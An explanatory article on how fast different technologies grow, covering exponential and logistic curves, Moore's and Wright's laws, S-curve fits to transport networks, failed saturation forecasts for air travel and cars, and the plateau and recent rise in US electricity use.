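# How fast different technologies grow, and whether their rates of progress can diverge

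## What a growth rate measures, and what it means for two rates to diverge

A technology's growth rate is the percentage by which a given measure of it rises in a year. These rates vary widely. Since the 1960s, chipmakers have raised the number of components on a microchip by tens of percent a year. Roads, pipes and power lines have mostly grown by a few percent a year over the long run, and some networks have stopped growing. Energy use in the United States has typically risen 2.9% a year since 1650, according to *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on the university blog Do the Math.

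Anyone forecasting a technology has to choose one of these rates, and over a couple of decades that choice usually matters more than the rest of the forecast. Projections that fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to fast progress in general involve the same choice on a larger scale, because they apply a rate seen in one technology to the others. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on what the rates measure.

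### Amount installed, amount used, and performance or cost per unit

Chips and pipes contrast partly because the usual figure for chips measures how good the product is, while the usual figure for pipes measures how much of it is in the ground. Neither figure measures how much people use the product.

| | Amount installed | Amount used | Performance or cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | kilometres of surfaced road | vehicle-kilometres driven in a year | travel speed, cost per kilometre travelled |
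| Electricity | kilometres of line, gigawatts of capacity | kilowatt-hours consumed in a year | fuel or money spent per kilowatt-hour |
| Water | kilometres of pipe | cubic metres delivered in a year | cost per cubic metre, share lost to leaks |
| Computing | chips in service | calculations carried out in a year | calculations per second or per dollar |

These measures can grow at different rates. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958, yet airlines carry far more people than they did in 1958. A forecaster who looked only at speed would conclude that aviation had barely grown since then.

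The distinction also affects the shape of the curve. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* draws on records of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. It finds that technologies do not follow the familiar S-shaped path of diffusion (their spread among users or across countries) when the data include how intensively each adopter uses them. For example, the share of households with a telephone levels off when every household has one, but the number of calls per household can keep growing.

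Even within the last column of the table, no single number is the right one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and that buyers' priorities among these may change. They settle for the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, mainly because that figure is available for many technologies. They concede that the unit itself changes over time, since a transistor in a modern chip is a different object from one sold separately decades ago.

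Chips have improved much faster than most other technologies, even when the comparison doesn't mix one technology's quality with another's size. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* compares them on performance alone, and most of the gains outside electronics lie between 1.5% and 3% a year, against 46% for chips. US corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year during the 20th century, and the light that indoor lamps give per watt rose by 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010.

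### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a yearly rate g, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

and its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in 35 years, at 2.9% in about 24 years, and at 40% in just over two.

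Many papers write the same growth as N₀ × e^(μt), where μ is a continuous rate. The continuous rate is almost equal to the annual rate for slow technologies (2% a year compounded is 1.98% continuous), but noticeably lower for fast ones. For example, IEEE Spectrum gives 46% for chips, which is the continuous rate for a doubling every 18 months. The same doubling time gives an annual increase of 59%.

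The chip trend has also changed pace. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes a doubling time that lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. These doubling times correspond to growth of 100%, 59% and 41% a year. All three rates have been called Moore's law, so a forecast that cites the law without giving a doubling time is hard to check.

### The logistic curve

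Growth in the amount installed rarely stays exponential, because a country needs only so many canals or telephones. The standard description is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The steepness k sets how fast the technology rises toward that ceiling, and t₀ is the inflection point, when the technology reaches half the ceiling and its yearly additions are largest.

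The continuous growth rate is k × (1 − N/L). When N is small relative to L, this is nearly k, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The percentage rate falls as N grows, even in years when yearly additions are still rising. People who track additions and people who track percentages can therefore disagree about whether a technology's growth is speeding up, even though both have calculated correctly.

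To find how long the whole process takes, set N to 10% of L. The exponential term must then equal 9, which happens ln 9 / k years before the inflection point. By symmetry the curve reaches 90% of L at ln 9 / k years after it. The growth duration, the time from 10% to 90%, is the sum:

growth duration = 2 ln 9 / k = ln 81 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

A technology with a steepness of k = 0.16, which is within the historical range, has a growth duration of 4.39 / 0.16, or about 27.5 years. It starts out growing by about 17% a year. Its continuous growth rate falls to 8% at the inflection point and to 1.6% at 90% of the ceiling.

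The 10% and 90% thresholds are a convention. Levinson (2026), in *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, shows that several rules for dating the stages of a logistic curve differ only in the pair of percentages they imply. For the same technology, the 27.5 years would become about 22 with a 15% to 85% window, and about 16.5 with a rule based on the curve's third derivative. Durations from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same window.

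The ceiling, L, is hard to estimate in practice. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience* that early data do not determine it, and that estimates often change a lot as new observations arrive.

### Why a share must flatten and a cost need not

Forecasting by extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues reviewed 25 such studies in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023) and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. That choice often depends partly on what is being measured.

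Solar panels supplied 5.3% of the world's electricity in 2023, according to Jakhmola and colleagues. Suppose a technology has a 5% share of some market and its share grows by 40% a year. Its product costs $100, and that cost is divided by 1.4 each year. The middle column of the table shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and k = ln 1.4, which at first grows at nearly the same pace.

| Year | Share, growing 40% every year | Share, on the logistic curve | Cost of one unit |
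|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | $100 |
| 3 | 14% | 13% | $36 |
| 6 | 38% | 28% | $13 |
| 9 | 103% (impossible) | 52% | $4.84 |
| 15 | impossible | 89% | $0.64 |
| 20 | impossible | 98% | $0.12 |

The exponential forecast for the share fails in the ninth year whatever happens to the technology, because no share can exceed 100%. An exponential forecast for the cost has no such limit, because repeatedly dividing the cost by 1.4 never brings it to zero, and the ratio of the old cost to the new one can rise indefinitely. In the first three years the two forecasts for the share differ by about a percentage point, so it would be hard to tell from early data which curve is right.

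Physics or economics may flatten a cost or performance trend, though arithmetic does not require it. The average speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year between 1900 and 1958, from ocean liners to the Boeing 707, and then stopped rising. Researchers disagree about how typical that is. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* cites S-curve models, in which growth slows as a technology matures, and these are compatible even with the record of transistor performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) takes the opposite view of the long run. It argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but that the flattening tends to affect one component or one firm while the wider technology keeps improving. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one technology. Propeller aircraft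 reached a speed limit, for example, but air travel kept getting faster for a while once jets were introduced.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about microchips. Researchers now use a broader version, the generalised Moore's law, in which many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year, each at its own rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it for the cost p of one unit as

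p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

with μ negative when the technology is getting cheaper. This yearly percentage change in cost or performance is the technology's improvement rate, and it has to stay separate from the growth rate of the amount installed.

Wright's law, or the experience curve, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It ties cost to cumulative production Q, the number of units that makers have ever produced, where p₁ is the cost of the first unit:

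p = p₁ × Q^ω

with ω again negative. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^ω. If ω is −0.32, every doubling takes off about 20%.

Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production, give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that if cumulative production grows at a constant continuous rate r, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = ωr. Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws on 62 technologies and found that they forecast almost equally well, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

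Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when production growth changes. Under Wright's law with ω at −0.32, a technology whose cumulative production grows by 25% a year gets about 7% cheaper a year. If that growth slows to 5%, the cost falls by only about 1.5% a year, whereas under Moore's law it would keep falling by 7%. So if growing production is what lowers costs, improvement will eventually slow as the amount installed saturates. That is a big assumption, and Lafond and colleagues note that lower prices can also increase production by raising demand.

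### Three questions in the word "diverge"

People who ask whether technologies can diverge may have any of three questions in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

In one kind of divergence, two technologies improve at steady but different rates. A chip trend that doubles every two years grows by roughly 40% a year, while US corn yields grow by 2% a year. Over 20 years, the chip trend improves by a factor of 1.40²⁰, or about 837, and corn yields improve by a factor of 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5. The faster technology pulls ahead by a factor of more than 560 without either rate changing, so a widening gap is not evidence of acceleration. The record already clearly shows this kind of divergence. Farmer and Lafond compare three energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has generally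 risen, and solar modules have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980.

Testing whether one technology can speed up while the others keep their old pace requires comparing when their growth rates change, which a table of average rates doesn't show. If chips went from 40% to 60% a year, for example, the test would be whether other technologies also sped up in those years. Growth rates co-move when they rise and fall together, whatever their levels, so a technology growing at 2% a year can co-move with one growing at 40%. Farmer and Lafond give a reason to expect some co-movement among closely related technologies. Hard drives depend on different physics from transistors, but computers need both, which couples the two tightly. Farmer and Lafond also found several clear breaks in trend among their 53 technologies, though a break in one series doesn't show whether the others broke at the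 same time.

A slow technology may hold back a fast one that depends on it. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, observes that the railway and the telegraph grew together in the United States, as did the road network and the pipelines that carried oil for cars. Technologies that need each other cannot diverge indefinitely in how much people use them, even if they improve at different rates.

For example, suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on calculation and 10 on physical construction, and neither can replace the other. Calculation gets faster by 40% a year and construction by 2%. In the first year the whole project speeds up by about 35%, so an observer might well conclude that it improves about as fast as computing. After 20 years, calculation is 837 times faster and takes less than three hours, but construction still takes 6.7 days. The whole project is then only about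 15 times faster than at the start, and it is speeding up by only about 2.4% a year.

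## Canals, railways, roads and air travel: S-curves, saturation and a forecast that can be checked

Transport networks have a longer record than most technologies, and some have already grown, levelled off and shrunk. Canal builders in the United States took about 70 years to complete a network of nearly 7,000 km, and more than half of it had closed by the end of the 19th century. American railways reached their greatest length in 1929 and had lost more than a third of it by 1986. Cases like these show how well an S-curve describes a technology once its growth is over. In the late 1980s, two researchers concluded from such cases that cars and air travel would soon level off, and enough time has passed to check their forecast.

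### Fitting curves to canals, railways and roads

*The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (Grübler, 1990) collected the lengths of transport networks in several countries over about 200 years and fitted growth curves to them. The table gives some of its logistic curves.

| Network | Ceiling | Inflection point | Growth duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, England | 5,880 km | 1784 | 84 years |
| Canals, France | 4,825 km | 1832 | 41 years |
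| Canals, United States | 7,010 km | 1835 | 31 years |
| Railways, France | 42,500 km | 1876 | 47 years |
| Railways, Germany | 66,800 km | 1882 | 57 years |
| Railways, United States | 526,100 km | 1891 | 55 years |
| Surfaced roads, United States | 6.04 million km | 1951 | 64 years |
| Surfaced roads, Soviet Union | 1.43 million km | 1980 | 66 years |

These durations imply that the networks grew by 5% to 15% a year in their early stages, with English canals growing slowest and American canals fastest. The ceiling comes from the fitted curve, so a real network may stop short of it. American railways stopped growing at 482,700 km, about 8% below the ceiling in the table.

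Fitting a logistic curve is easy if the ceiling is known. Each year's length is expressed as a fraction F of the ceiling, and ln(F / (1 − F)) rises in a straight line over time, which ordinary regression can find. If the ceiling is unknown, a computer has to search for the combination of ceiling, inflection point and steepness that gives the smallest squared errors. Grübler used both approaches, tried several kinds of S-curve, and kept those that fit best, usually measured by R², which equals 1 when a curve passes through every data point. Nearly all his curves have an R² above 0.9, and most are above 0.99.

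Those scores are weak evidence that the ceiling is right, as his own tests on completed railway networks show. For Britain, he fitted curves to data from 1855 to 1912 and compared the estimated ceilings with the 32,850 km that the network reached in 1928. A logistic curve gave an almost exact ceiling of 32,924 km, with an R² of 0.9938. A more flexible S-curve had the highest R² of all those he tried on these data, 0.9960, but its ceiling of 41,667 km was 27% too high.

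Grübler used United States data up to 1920, almost 30 years after the inflection point. Three ways of fitting a logistic curve gave ceilings between 309,000 and 333,000 miles. The Gompertz curve, an S-curve that flattens more gradually, gave 496,000 miles with an R² of about 0.996, much the same as the better logistic fits. The network peaked at 300,000 miles. Grübler warns that R² values from different fitting methods are only partly comparable, which is another reason not to choose a ceiling by its R².

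Railway traffic, equipment and prices did not follow the same curve as track length. American railway travel peaked in 1920, at 1.2 billion passengers and 47 billion passenger-miles, nine years before the tracks reached their greatest length. Locomotives kept improving long after the network began to shrink, with diesel engines going from 1% of the American fleet in 1938 to more than 99% by the 1960s. French railway tariffs fell by half between 1845 and 1913, or about 1% a year, and German tariffs fell by a quarter, or about 0.4% a year. Railways were spreading at 8% to 10% a year, so their prices fell at a tenth of that pace or less.

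### How one network succeeds another

In the United States, canals grew fastest in 1835, railways in 1891 and surfaced roads in 1951. These inflection points are 55 to 60 years apart. The ceiling on the length of the railway network was 75 times that of the canals, and the ceiling for surfaced roads was more than 11 times that of the railways. The total length of the country's transport networks could therefore keep growing while the canals, and later the railways, shrank.

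Nakicenovic (1987), in *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, measured this succession by each network's share of the total length. The railways' share peaked in the 1870s, about half a century before their length did, because surfaced roads were already growing faster. The share of surfaced roads began to fall in the 1970s, while their length was still increasing. Nakicenovic concluded that a falling share gives early warning that a network will stop growing, but for railways the warning came too early to be of much use. The shares also depend on what counts as length, since he included air routes, which aren't built the way roads are.

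Traffic figures avoid that problem, and they show that a new technology does not always increase the total. In the late 1920s, ships carried more than 2 million passengers a year across the Atlantic. By the mid-1950s, ships and propeller aircraft carried about a million each, so aircraft had taken half the market without enlarging it. Jets then replaced both, and total traffic rose about tenfold in 30 years. Passenger traffic on French roads also grew after the car arrived. It had stayed at about a billion passenger-kilometres a year before then, and was 40 times higher by the end of the 1930s.

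Grübler argues that each network had mostly stopped growing, for reasons of its own, before the next one displaced it. England had already built over 90% of its eventual canal length by 1830, when railways were just starting. Cars mainly replaced horses until the end of the 1930s, and they brought passengers to the railways as well as taking them away. On this view, competition explains why the old networks shrank, but not why they stopped growing. The argument is plausible for English canals because the dates are clear. It is weaker for railways, because the network peaked just as the Great Depression began, and investors could have held back because they expected competition from cars, even before cars took much traffic.

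### Do growth phases and saturations cluster in time?

Grübler also claimed that different technologies in different countries tend to saturate at about the same time, which he called a "season of saturations". This fits the theory of long waves, in which economies go through cycles of roughly 50 years, each based on a group of technologies that need one another, such as coal, steam engines and railways, or oil, cars and roads. According to the theory, these technologies create demand for new equipment while they are spreading. Once they have spread, only replacement demand is left, and the economy slows until the next group is large enough to matter. If the theory is right, the growth rates of many technologies rise and fall together, and it is probably the strongest historical case for this view.

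The main evidence is the timing of railway peaks. The British network was longest in 1928, the American and Dutch networks in 1929, the Danish in 1932, the Belgian and French in 1933, the Swiss in 1937, the Swedish and Greek in 1938 and the Italian in 1940. Canal networks in England, France and the United States all stopped growing around the 1860s, although England had started building decades earlier.

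Late starters seem to catch up by growing faster. Steamships reached 1% of merchant tonnage in the United States in 1817 and in Germany in 1852, a gap of 35 years. They reached 90% in the leading shipping countries between 1913 and 1929, a gap of only 16 years. Late starters also tended to build less. Apart from Japan, countries that began their railways later ended up with less track per square kilometre of land.

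The clustering of the ten railway peaks is surely real. If the networks had peaked at random points in a 55-year cycle, the chance that all ten would fall within the same 12 years would be well under one in 10,000. But the countries were not independent. They bought similar equipment, borrowed in the same capital markets and went through the same Depression. The ten peaks may therefore be closer to one observation than to ten, which would be too few to establish a cycle.

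The seasons are also not very regular. Grübler places them around the 1860s, in the 1920s, and around 1970, when railways had nearly finished replacing steam locomotives, so the gaps are about 60 and 45 years. Because each season lasts about a decade and the spacing can vary this much, many turning points will fall near a season by chance. Two centuries contain only about four 50-year cycles, and smoothing a random series can produce apparent waves.

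Exceptions add to the difficulty. Germany and Russia kept building canals after 1870, and the Soviet Union doubled its inherited railway network while other industrial countries were closing lines. Grübler reasonably attributes these cases to late national unification and a planned economy, but an explanation found afterwards doesn't help to predict the next exception. Some of the dates also come from the fitted curves rather than the records, including the years when steamships reached 90%.

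Even if the clustering is real, it concerns the amount installed and doesn't show that railways, ships and roads all began to improve faster in the same years. The railway tariffs suggest that improvement was slow even during a boom. The long-wave account predicted that the next season would come in the early 21st century and would include cars and air travel.

### The forecasts for air travel and cars

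Air travel was growing quickly when IIASA's researchers studied it. The number of commercial aircraft had roughly tripled since the 1950s, and the capacity of each aircraft had grown much more. A DC-3 of 1935 could produce about 7,400 passenger-kilometres an hour (21 passengers at about 350 km/h), and a Boeing 747 of 1969 could produce about 500,000. Capacity therefore grew by about 13% a year, more because aircraft became larger than because they became faster. The inflation-adjusted cost of a passenger-mile in the United States changed more slowly, falling nearly 3% a year, from about 28 cents in the mid-1920s to under 5 cents in the 1980s.

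Nakicenovic fitted a logistic curve to world air traffic in passenger-kilometres. The curve had its inflection point in about 1977 and levelled off after 2000 at about 40% above the traffic at the time of the fit. Grübler quotes a later estimate by Nakicenovic, with the same inflection date, that put the ceiling at about 200 million passenger-kilometres an hour, or 1.75 trillion a year.

Grübler made his own estimate in tonne-kilometres, which let him combine cargo and mail with passengers, counted at 90 kg each. He estimated the ceiling at 289 billion tonne-kilometres a year, with a 90% chance that it lay between 243 and 335 billion. A year later, in *Evolution of Transport Systems*, Grübler and Nakicenovic (1991) expected air traffic to grow by another 60% to 80% and the world's car fleet by another 20% to 40%. They thought both would stop growing within 20 to 30 years.

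| Forecast | Expected ceiling | Outcome (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| World air passengers, Nakicenovic | 1.75 trillion passenger-km a year | more than 8 trillion in 2019 |
| World air traffic with cargo, Grübler | 289 billion tonne-km a year | more than 720 billion in 2019 from passengers alone |
| World air traffic, Grübler and Nakicenovic | 60% to 80% above the level then | at least three times the level then |
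| World car fleet, Grübler | 464 million cars, around 2010 | about 700 million in 2010 |
| World car fleet, Grübler and Nakicenovic | 20% to 40% above the level then | about 75% above it by 2010, and still growing |

The air forecasts failed badly. By 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the total distance passengers flew was more than four and a half times Nakicenovic's ceiling and more than six times the level when he made the forecast. It was also more than twice the upper end of Grübler's 90% range. The car forecasts missed by less, but the fleet still passed the top of Grübler's 90% range, 524 million cars, well before 2010, when he had expected it to level off.

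The car scenario assumed that countries that adopted cars late would never reach ownership rates close to those of the early adopters, because late adopters of railways had never caught up. But much of the later growth in car ownership came from these countries, above all China. The analogy probably failed because a railway network serves a whole territory and is expensive to duplicate, whereas people buy cars one at a time as their incomes rise.

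These failures also count against the long-wave hypothesis. World air traffic and the world car fleet were two of the main technologies in the predicted next season of saturations, and neither saturated on schedule.

The forecast for British railways shows that a good match can also be misleading. Grübler fitted a declining logistic curve to data from 1928 to 1960, and it gave almost the right length for 1986. But the network shrank faster than the curve predicted during the 1960s and then hardly at all, so by 1986 the curve had fallen to nearly the same length. The same curve would leave Britain with under 2,000 km of railway by the early 2020s, but it still has about 16,000 km.

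### Why early data fit many ceilings

A worked example helps explain such large misses. Suppose a network has 1 unit of length in year 0 and 20 units in year 20. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100, 200 and 400 units can all pass through both points, with a steepness of 0.160, 0.155 and 0.152 respectively.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
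| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 55 | 69 | 78 |
| 40 | 86 | 142 | 210 |

During the first 20 years, the three curves never differ by more than 6%. Grübler assumed errors of 5% or 10% in several of his series, so one could hardly tell these ceilings apart using historical data of that quality. Twenty years later, the highest curve is almost two and a half times the lowest.

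This happens because the ceiling affects the logistic growth rate only through the term (1 − N/L). At 5 units of length, a ceiling of 100 lowers the growth rate by 5%, and a ceiling of 400 lowers it by about 1%, so a curve with the higher ceiling and a slightly smaller steepness grows at nearly the same rate. A fit can start to identify the ceiling only when the slowdown is large compared with the noise, usually somewhere near the inflection point.

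Grübler took his rule of thumb for how much data is enough from a 1986 study by Debecker and Modis, who fitted logistic curves to over 35,000 simulated data sets. They concluded that if the data reach at least the inflection point and are reasonably precise, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. By this rule, the air forecast should have been reliable, since its curve put traffic at about 71% of the ceiling, past the inflection point.

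But the 71% came from the fit. The same traffic was less than 16% of the traffic in 2019. A forecaster can't use the rule without knowing where the inflection point is, and that depends on the ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to find. The simulations also start from logistic data, so they test how noise affects a correct model but not what happens if the model is wrong.

The logistic model was probably wrong for air travel. Percentage growth had slowed since the early years of commercial flight, and a logistic curve fitted to slowing growth always implies a ceiling, because the curve's growth rate has to fall to zero. But traffic kept growing by an average of 5% to 6% a year until 2019. Growth that slows to a steady percentage rate is hard to tell from logistic growth until the rate stops falling.

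People may also find a new use for a technology after it has filled its first one. The world's car fleet grew by about 30% a year until 1930, and Grübler found that a logistic curve with a ceiling of 34.6 million cars fits that period well. According to Nakicenovic, many analysts in the late 1920s thought the American car market was saturated. They were right in the sense that cars had almost finished replacing horses. Then people began to use cars for commuting, holidays and long journeys, and by 1985 there were close to 400 million cars, more than 11 times the first ceiling.

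Nakicenovic asked whether air travel would enter another phase of growth after it levelled off, and Grübler thought a second expansion after 2000 was possible. This qualification is sensible, but it makes the method much less useful for forecasting. If a new S-curve can begin at any time, a ceiling applies only to the current use of the technology, and data on that use can't show when the next curve will start.

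The forecast for road vehicles in the United States did better. Grübler estimated a ceiling of 353 million vehicles when there were 176.5 million on the road, with a 90% range of 207 to 516 million. That range is very wide, running from 17% growth to almost a tripling. Still, his central curve would put the fleet at a little over 300 million in the early 2020s, and the actual number is about 280 million. It probably helped that the ceiling was roughly one vehicle per inhabitant. There are practical reasons to expect car ownership to slow near that level, but there was no comparable limit on how far people might fly.

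## Electricity grids: decades of fast growth, a plateau, and renewed demand

Electricity, like air travel, has no obvious limit on use per person. In the United States, electricity use grew for most of the 20th century, often doubling within a decade. It then stayed almost level from 2007 to 2020 and has since started to rise again. Official statistics count installed capacity and electricity use separately, so the two are easy to compare.

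### Use and capacity by decade

The table's growth rates before 1950 come from the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a mid-1980s chapter on electricity and economic growth. The later rates for electricity use are calculated from sales figures in the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electricity End Use, 1949-2011* and *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The later rates for capacity, the most that all power plants together can produce at one moment, are calculated from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

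| Period | Yearly growth in electricity use | Yearly growth in generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1912 | 15.5% | |
| 1912–1920 | 10.8% | |
| 1920–1930 | 7.3% | |
| 1930–1940 | 4.6% | |
| 1940–1950 | 7.9% | |
| 1950–1960 | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| 1960–1970 | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 2010–2020 | −0.1% | 0.7% |
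| 2020–2025 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The capacity figure for the 1980s is somewhat too high because EIA began counting non-utility plants in 1989. The sales figures leave out electricity that factories and other sites generate for themselves, which was about 3% of all electricity use in 2025.

Between 1902 and 1912, electricity use grew fast enough to double in less than five years, though from a tiny base. It also grew over the Great Depression as a whole, declining only slightly when national output fell by almost a third after 1929.

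The first clear break came in 1973. Electricity sales had grown by about 7% a year in the early 1970s and reached 1,713 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 1973, then fell in 1974 for the first time in the postwar series. From then until 2000, growth was closer to linear than exponential, averaging 63 billion kWh a year, compared with about 100 billion in the five years before the break. Sales reached 3,765 billion kWh in 2007 and were slightly lower in 2020. According to EIA's *Electricity explained*, total use fell in only 12 years between 1950 and 2025, nine of them after 2007.

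The history of electricity sales looks like a logistic curve, but the close match is probably partly luck, because growth stopped abruptly instead of tapering off. If the inflection point was in 1973, the ceiling would be twice that year's sales, or about 3,430 billion kWh, only 9% below the plateau of 2007 to 2020. Nobody could have made that forecast in 1973, because sales were still growing at 7% a year, while a logistic curve that starts at 9% has slowed to about 4.4% by its inflection point.

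Electricity sales rose by 2.6% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, when they reached a record 4,058 billion kWh. In the first half of 2026 they were 1.2% higher than a year earlier. Commercial customers, which include data centres, accounted for almost all of that increase, while homes used slightly less. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that power-sector generation will grow by 2.7% in 2026, partly because of a hot summer, and by 1.2% in 2027.

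Capacity has sometimes grown faster than electricity use. Between 2000 and 2010, companies nearly doubled gas-fired capacity, from 220 to 405 gigawatts, while electricity sales grew by less than 1% a year. Between 2020 and 2025, solar capacity tripled and battery capacity rose from 1.5 to 43 gigawatts. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and batteries only store power that other plants generate. As a result, each kilowatt of capacity produced about 3,500 kWh in 2025, compared with about 4,600 in 1970.

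### Electricity use and economic growth

Electricity use and national output rose together for so long that many analysts treated the link as fixed. The National Academies' chapter found that between 1947 and 1983, each additional dollar of output, in 1972 prices, went with about 2.12 kWh of additional electricity use. In symbols, where E is electricity use, Y is output and a is a constant:

E = a + 2.12 × Y

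The constant was negative, so the economy used less than 2.12 kWh per dollar on average. The ratio of electricity's percentage growth rate to the economy's is 2.12 divided by that average. Soon after the war the average was about 0.7 kWh, so the formula implies that electricity use grew about three times as fast as output. By 1983 the average was 1.57 kWh, and the ratio had fallen to 1.35. Percentage growth in electricity use could therefore slow a great deal relative to the economy's without any change in the underlying relationship.

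The actual ratio fell from an average of about 2 before 1973 to about 1 in the early 1980s. The National Academies' chapter concluded that electricity use and economic output would probably stay strongly correlated, but that electricity growth could fall behind if use per dollar of output levelled off within each sector of the economy.

Real output roughly tripled between 1983 and 2025. If the postwar relationship between output and electricity use had held, electricity use would have grown to about 3.7 times its 1983 level, but sales grew to only 1.9 times theirs.

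*Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, divides the period since 1950 into three phases. Electricity use grew faster than gross domestic product (GDP) until 1973, because the economy was still switching to electricity. It then grew at nearly the same pace as GDP until the mid-1990s, and after that GDP grew faster. The gap was widest after the financial crisis. ACEEE's *US electricity use is no longer growing* (2016) reports that electricity use in 2015 was almost the same as in 2010, although the economy had grown by 11%.

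The sales figures miss the output of solar panels on homes and businesses. With Koomey's correction for this, electricity use didn't grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Those increases are close to the pace of economic growth, but Koomey considers one or two years too few to establish a trend.

### Why use stopped growing

EIA's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* (2013) gave four reasons for the slowdown: population growth had slowed, most households already owned the main appliances, those appliances had become more efficient, and the economy had shifted toward industries that need less energy.

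The spread of appliances explains much of the earlier boom. In 1950, lighting, water heating, refrigeration and cooking made up about four fifths of household electricity use. Use per household customer more than doubled over the next ten years, and the National Academies' chapter attributes over half of the increase to refrigerators, water heaters and televisions. Households bought larger refrigerators, many of them frost-free, and the number heating water with electricity more than doubled. Once a household has made these changes, its electricity use grows mainly if it adds new kinds of appliances.

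Efficiency gains then slowed the growth of electricity sales, which shows that fast improvement in one measure can slow growth in another. EIA calculated that a new refrigerator in 2013 used less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s, even though it was bigger. That is a fall of about 3% a year, faster than most of the improvement rates outside electronics in the first section.

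The move away from heavy industry was probably not the main cause of the plateau. Industrial electricity sales peaked around 2000 and fell by 9% over the following decade, but if they had stayed level, total sales would still have grown by only about 1.2% a year, instead of 0.9%. Between 2010 and 2019, sales to homes, businesses and industry each changed by no more than about 3%. If industrial decline had been the main cause, sales to homes and businesses should have kept growing. Efficiency and saturation fit the pattern better, though sales figures alone can't separate the two. ACEEE, which promotes energy efficiency, also credits building codes and federal and state product standards.

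### The same technology in China, India and Germany

American electricity use flattened while generation grew very quickly in India and China. *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) compares electricity generation between 2000 and 2024. Generation in the United States stayed near 4,000 billion kWh a year. India's rose from 600 billion to over 2,000 billion kWh, a little over 5% a year. China's rose from just over 1,000 billion to over 10,000 billion kWh, roughly 9% a year, about as fast as American use grew in the 1950s.

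These countries could all buy much the same turbines, transformers and cables, so the technology can't explain why their electricity use grew at different rates. China had far more homes and factories still to supply. The growth rate therefore depends on the country and the stage it has reached, and a world average would not fit any of the three.

As with cars, the level at which one country's electricity generation per person plateaus is a weak guide to where another's will level off. American generation flattened at about 13,000 kWh per person a year. German generation has been roughly flat for 25 years, with a slight decline recently, and stands at about 7,000 kWh per person. China, also at about 7,000 kWh in 2024, could nearly double its generation per person before reaching the American level, but it is already at the German one. The plateau seems to depend on a country's industry, climate,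 prices and housing.

### Efficiency and line losses

The grid has improved much more slowly than it has grown. One measure of improvement is the share of generated electricity lost before it reaches customers, mostly as heat in wires and transformers.

| Year | Generation (billion kWh) | Lost or unaccounted for (billion kWh) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 334 | 44 | 13.2% |
| 1970 | 1,535 | 145 | 9.4% |
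| 1990 | 3,038 | 203 | 6.7% |
| 2024 | 4,304 | about 220 | 5.1% |

The first two rows come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) and the third from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2012). The last row uses the 2024 totals in EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025), adjusted for trade with Canada and Mexico.

The rate of improvement depends heavily on whether one measures the share of electricity lost or the share delivered. The share lost fell by about 1.3% a year between 1950 and 2024, while the share delivered rose from 87% to 95%, or only 0.12% a year. The share delivered matters more to customers, and it can't rise much further, because a grid with no losses would deliver only about 5% more electricity from the same plants.

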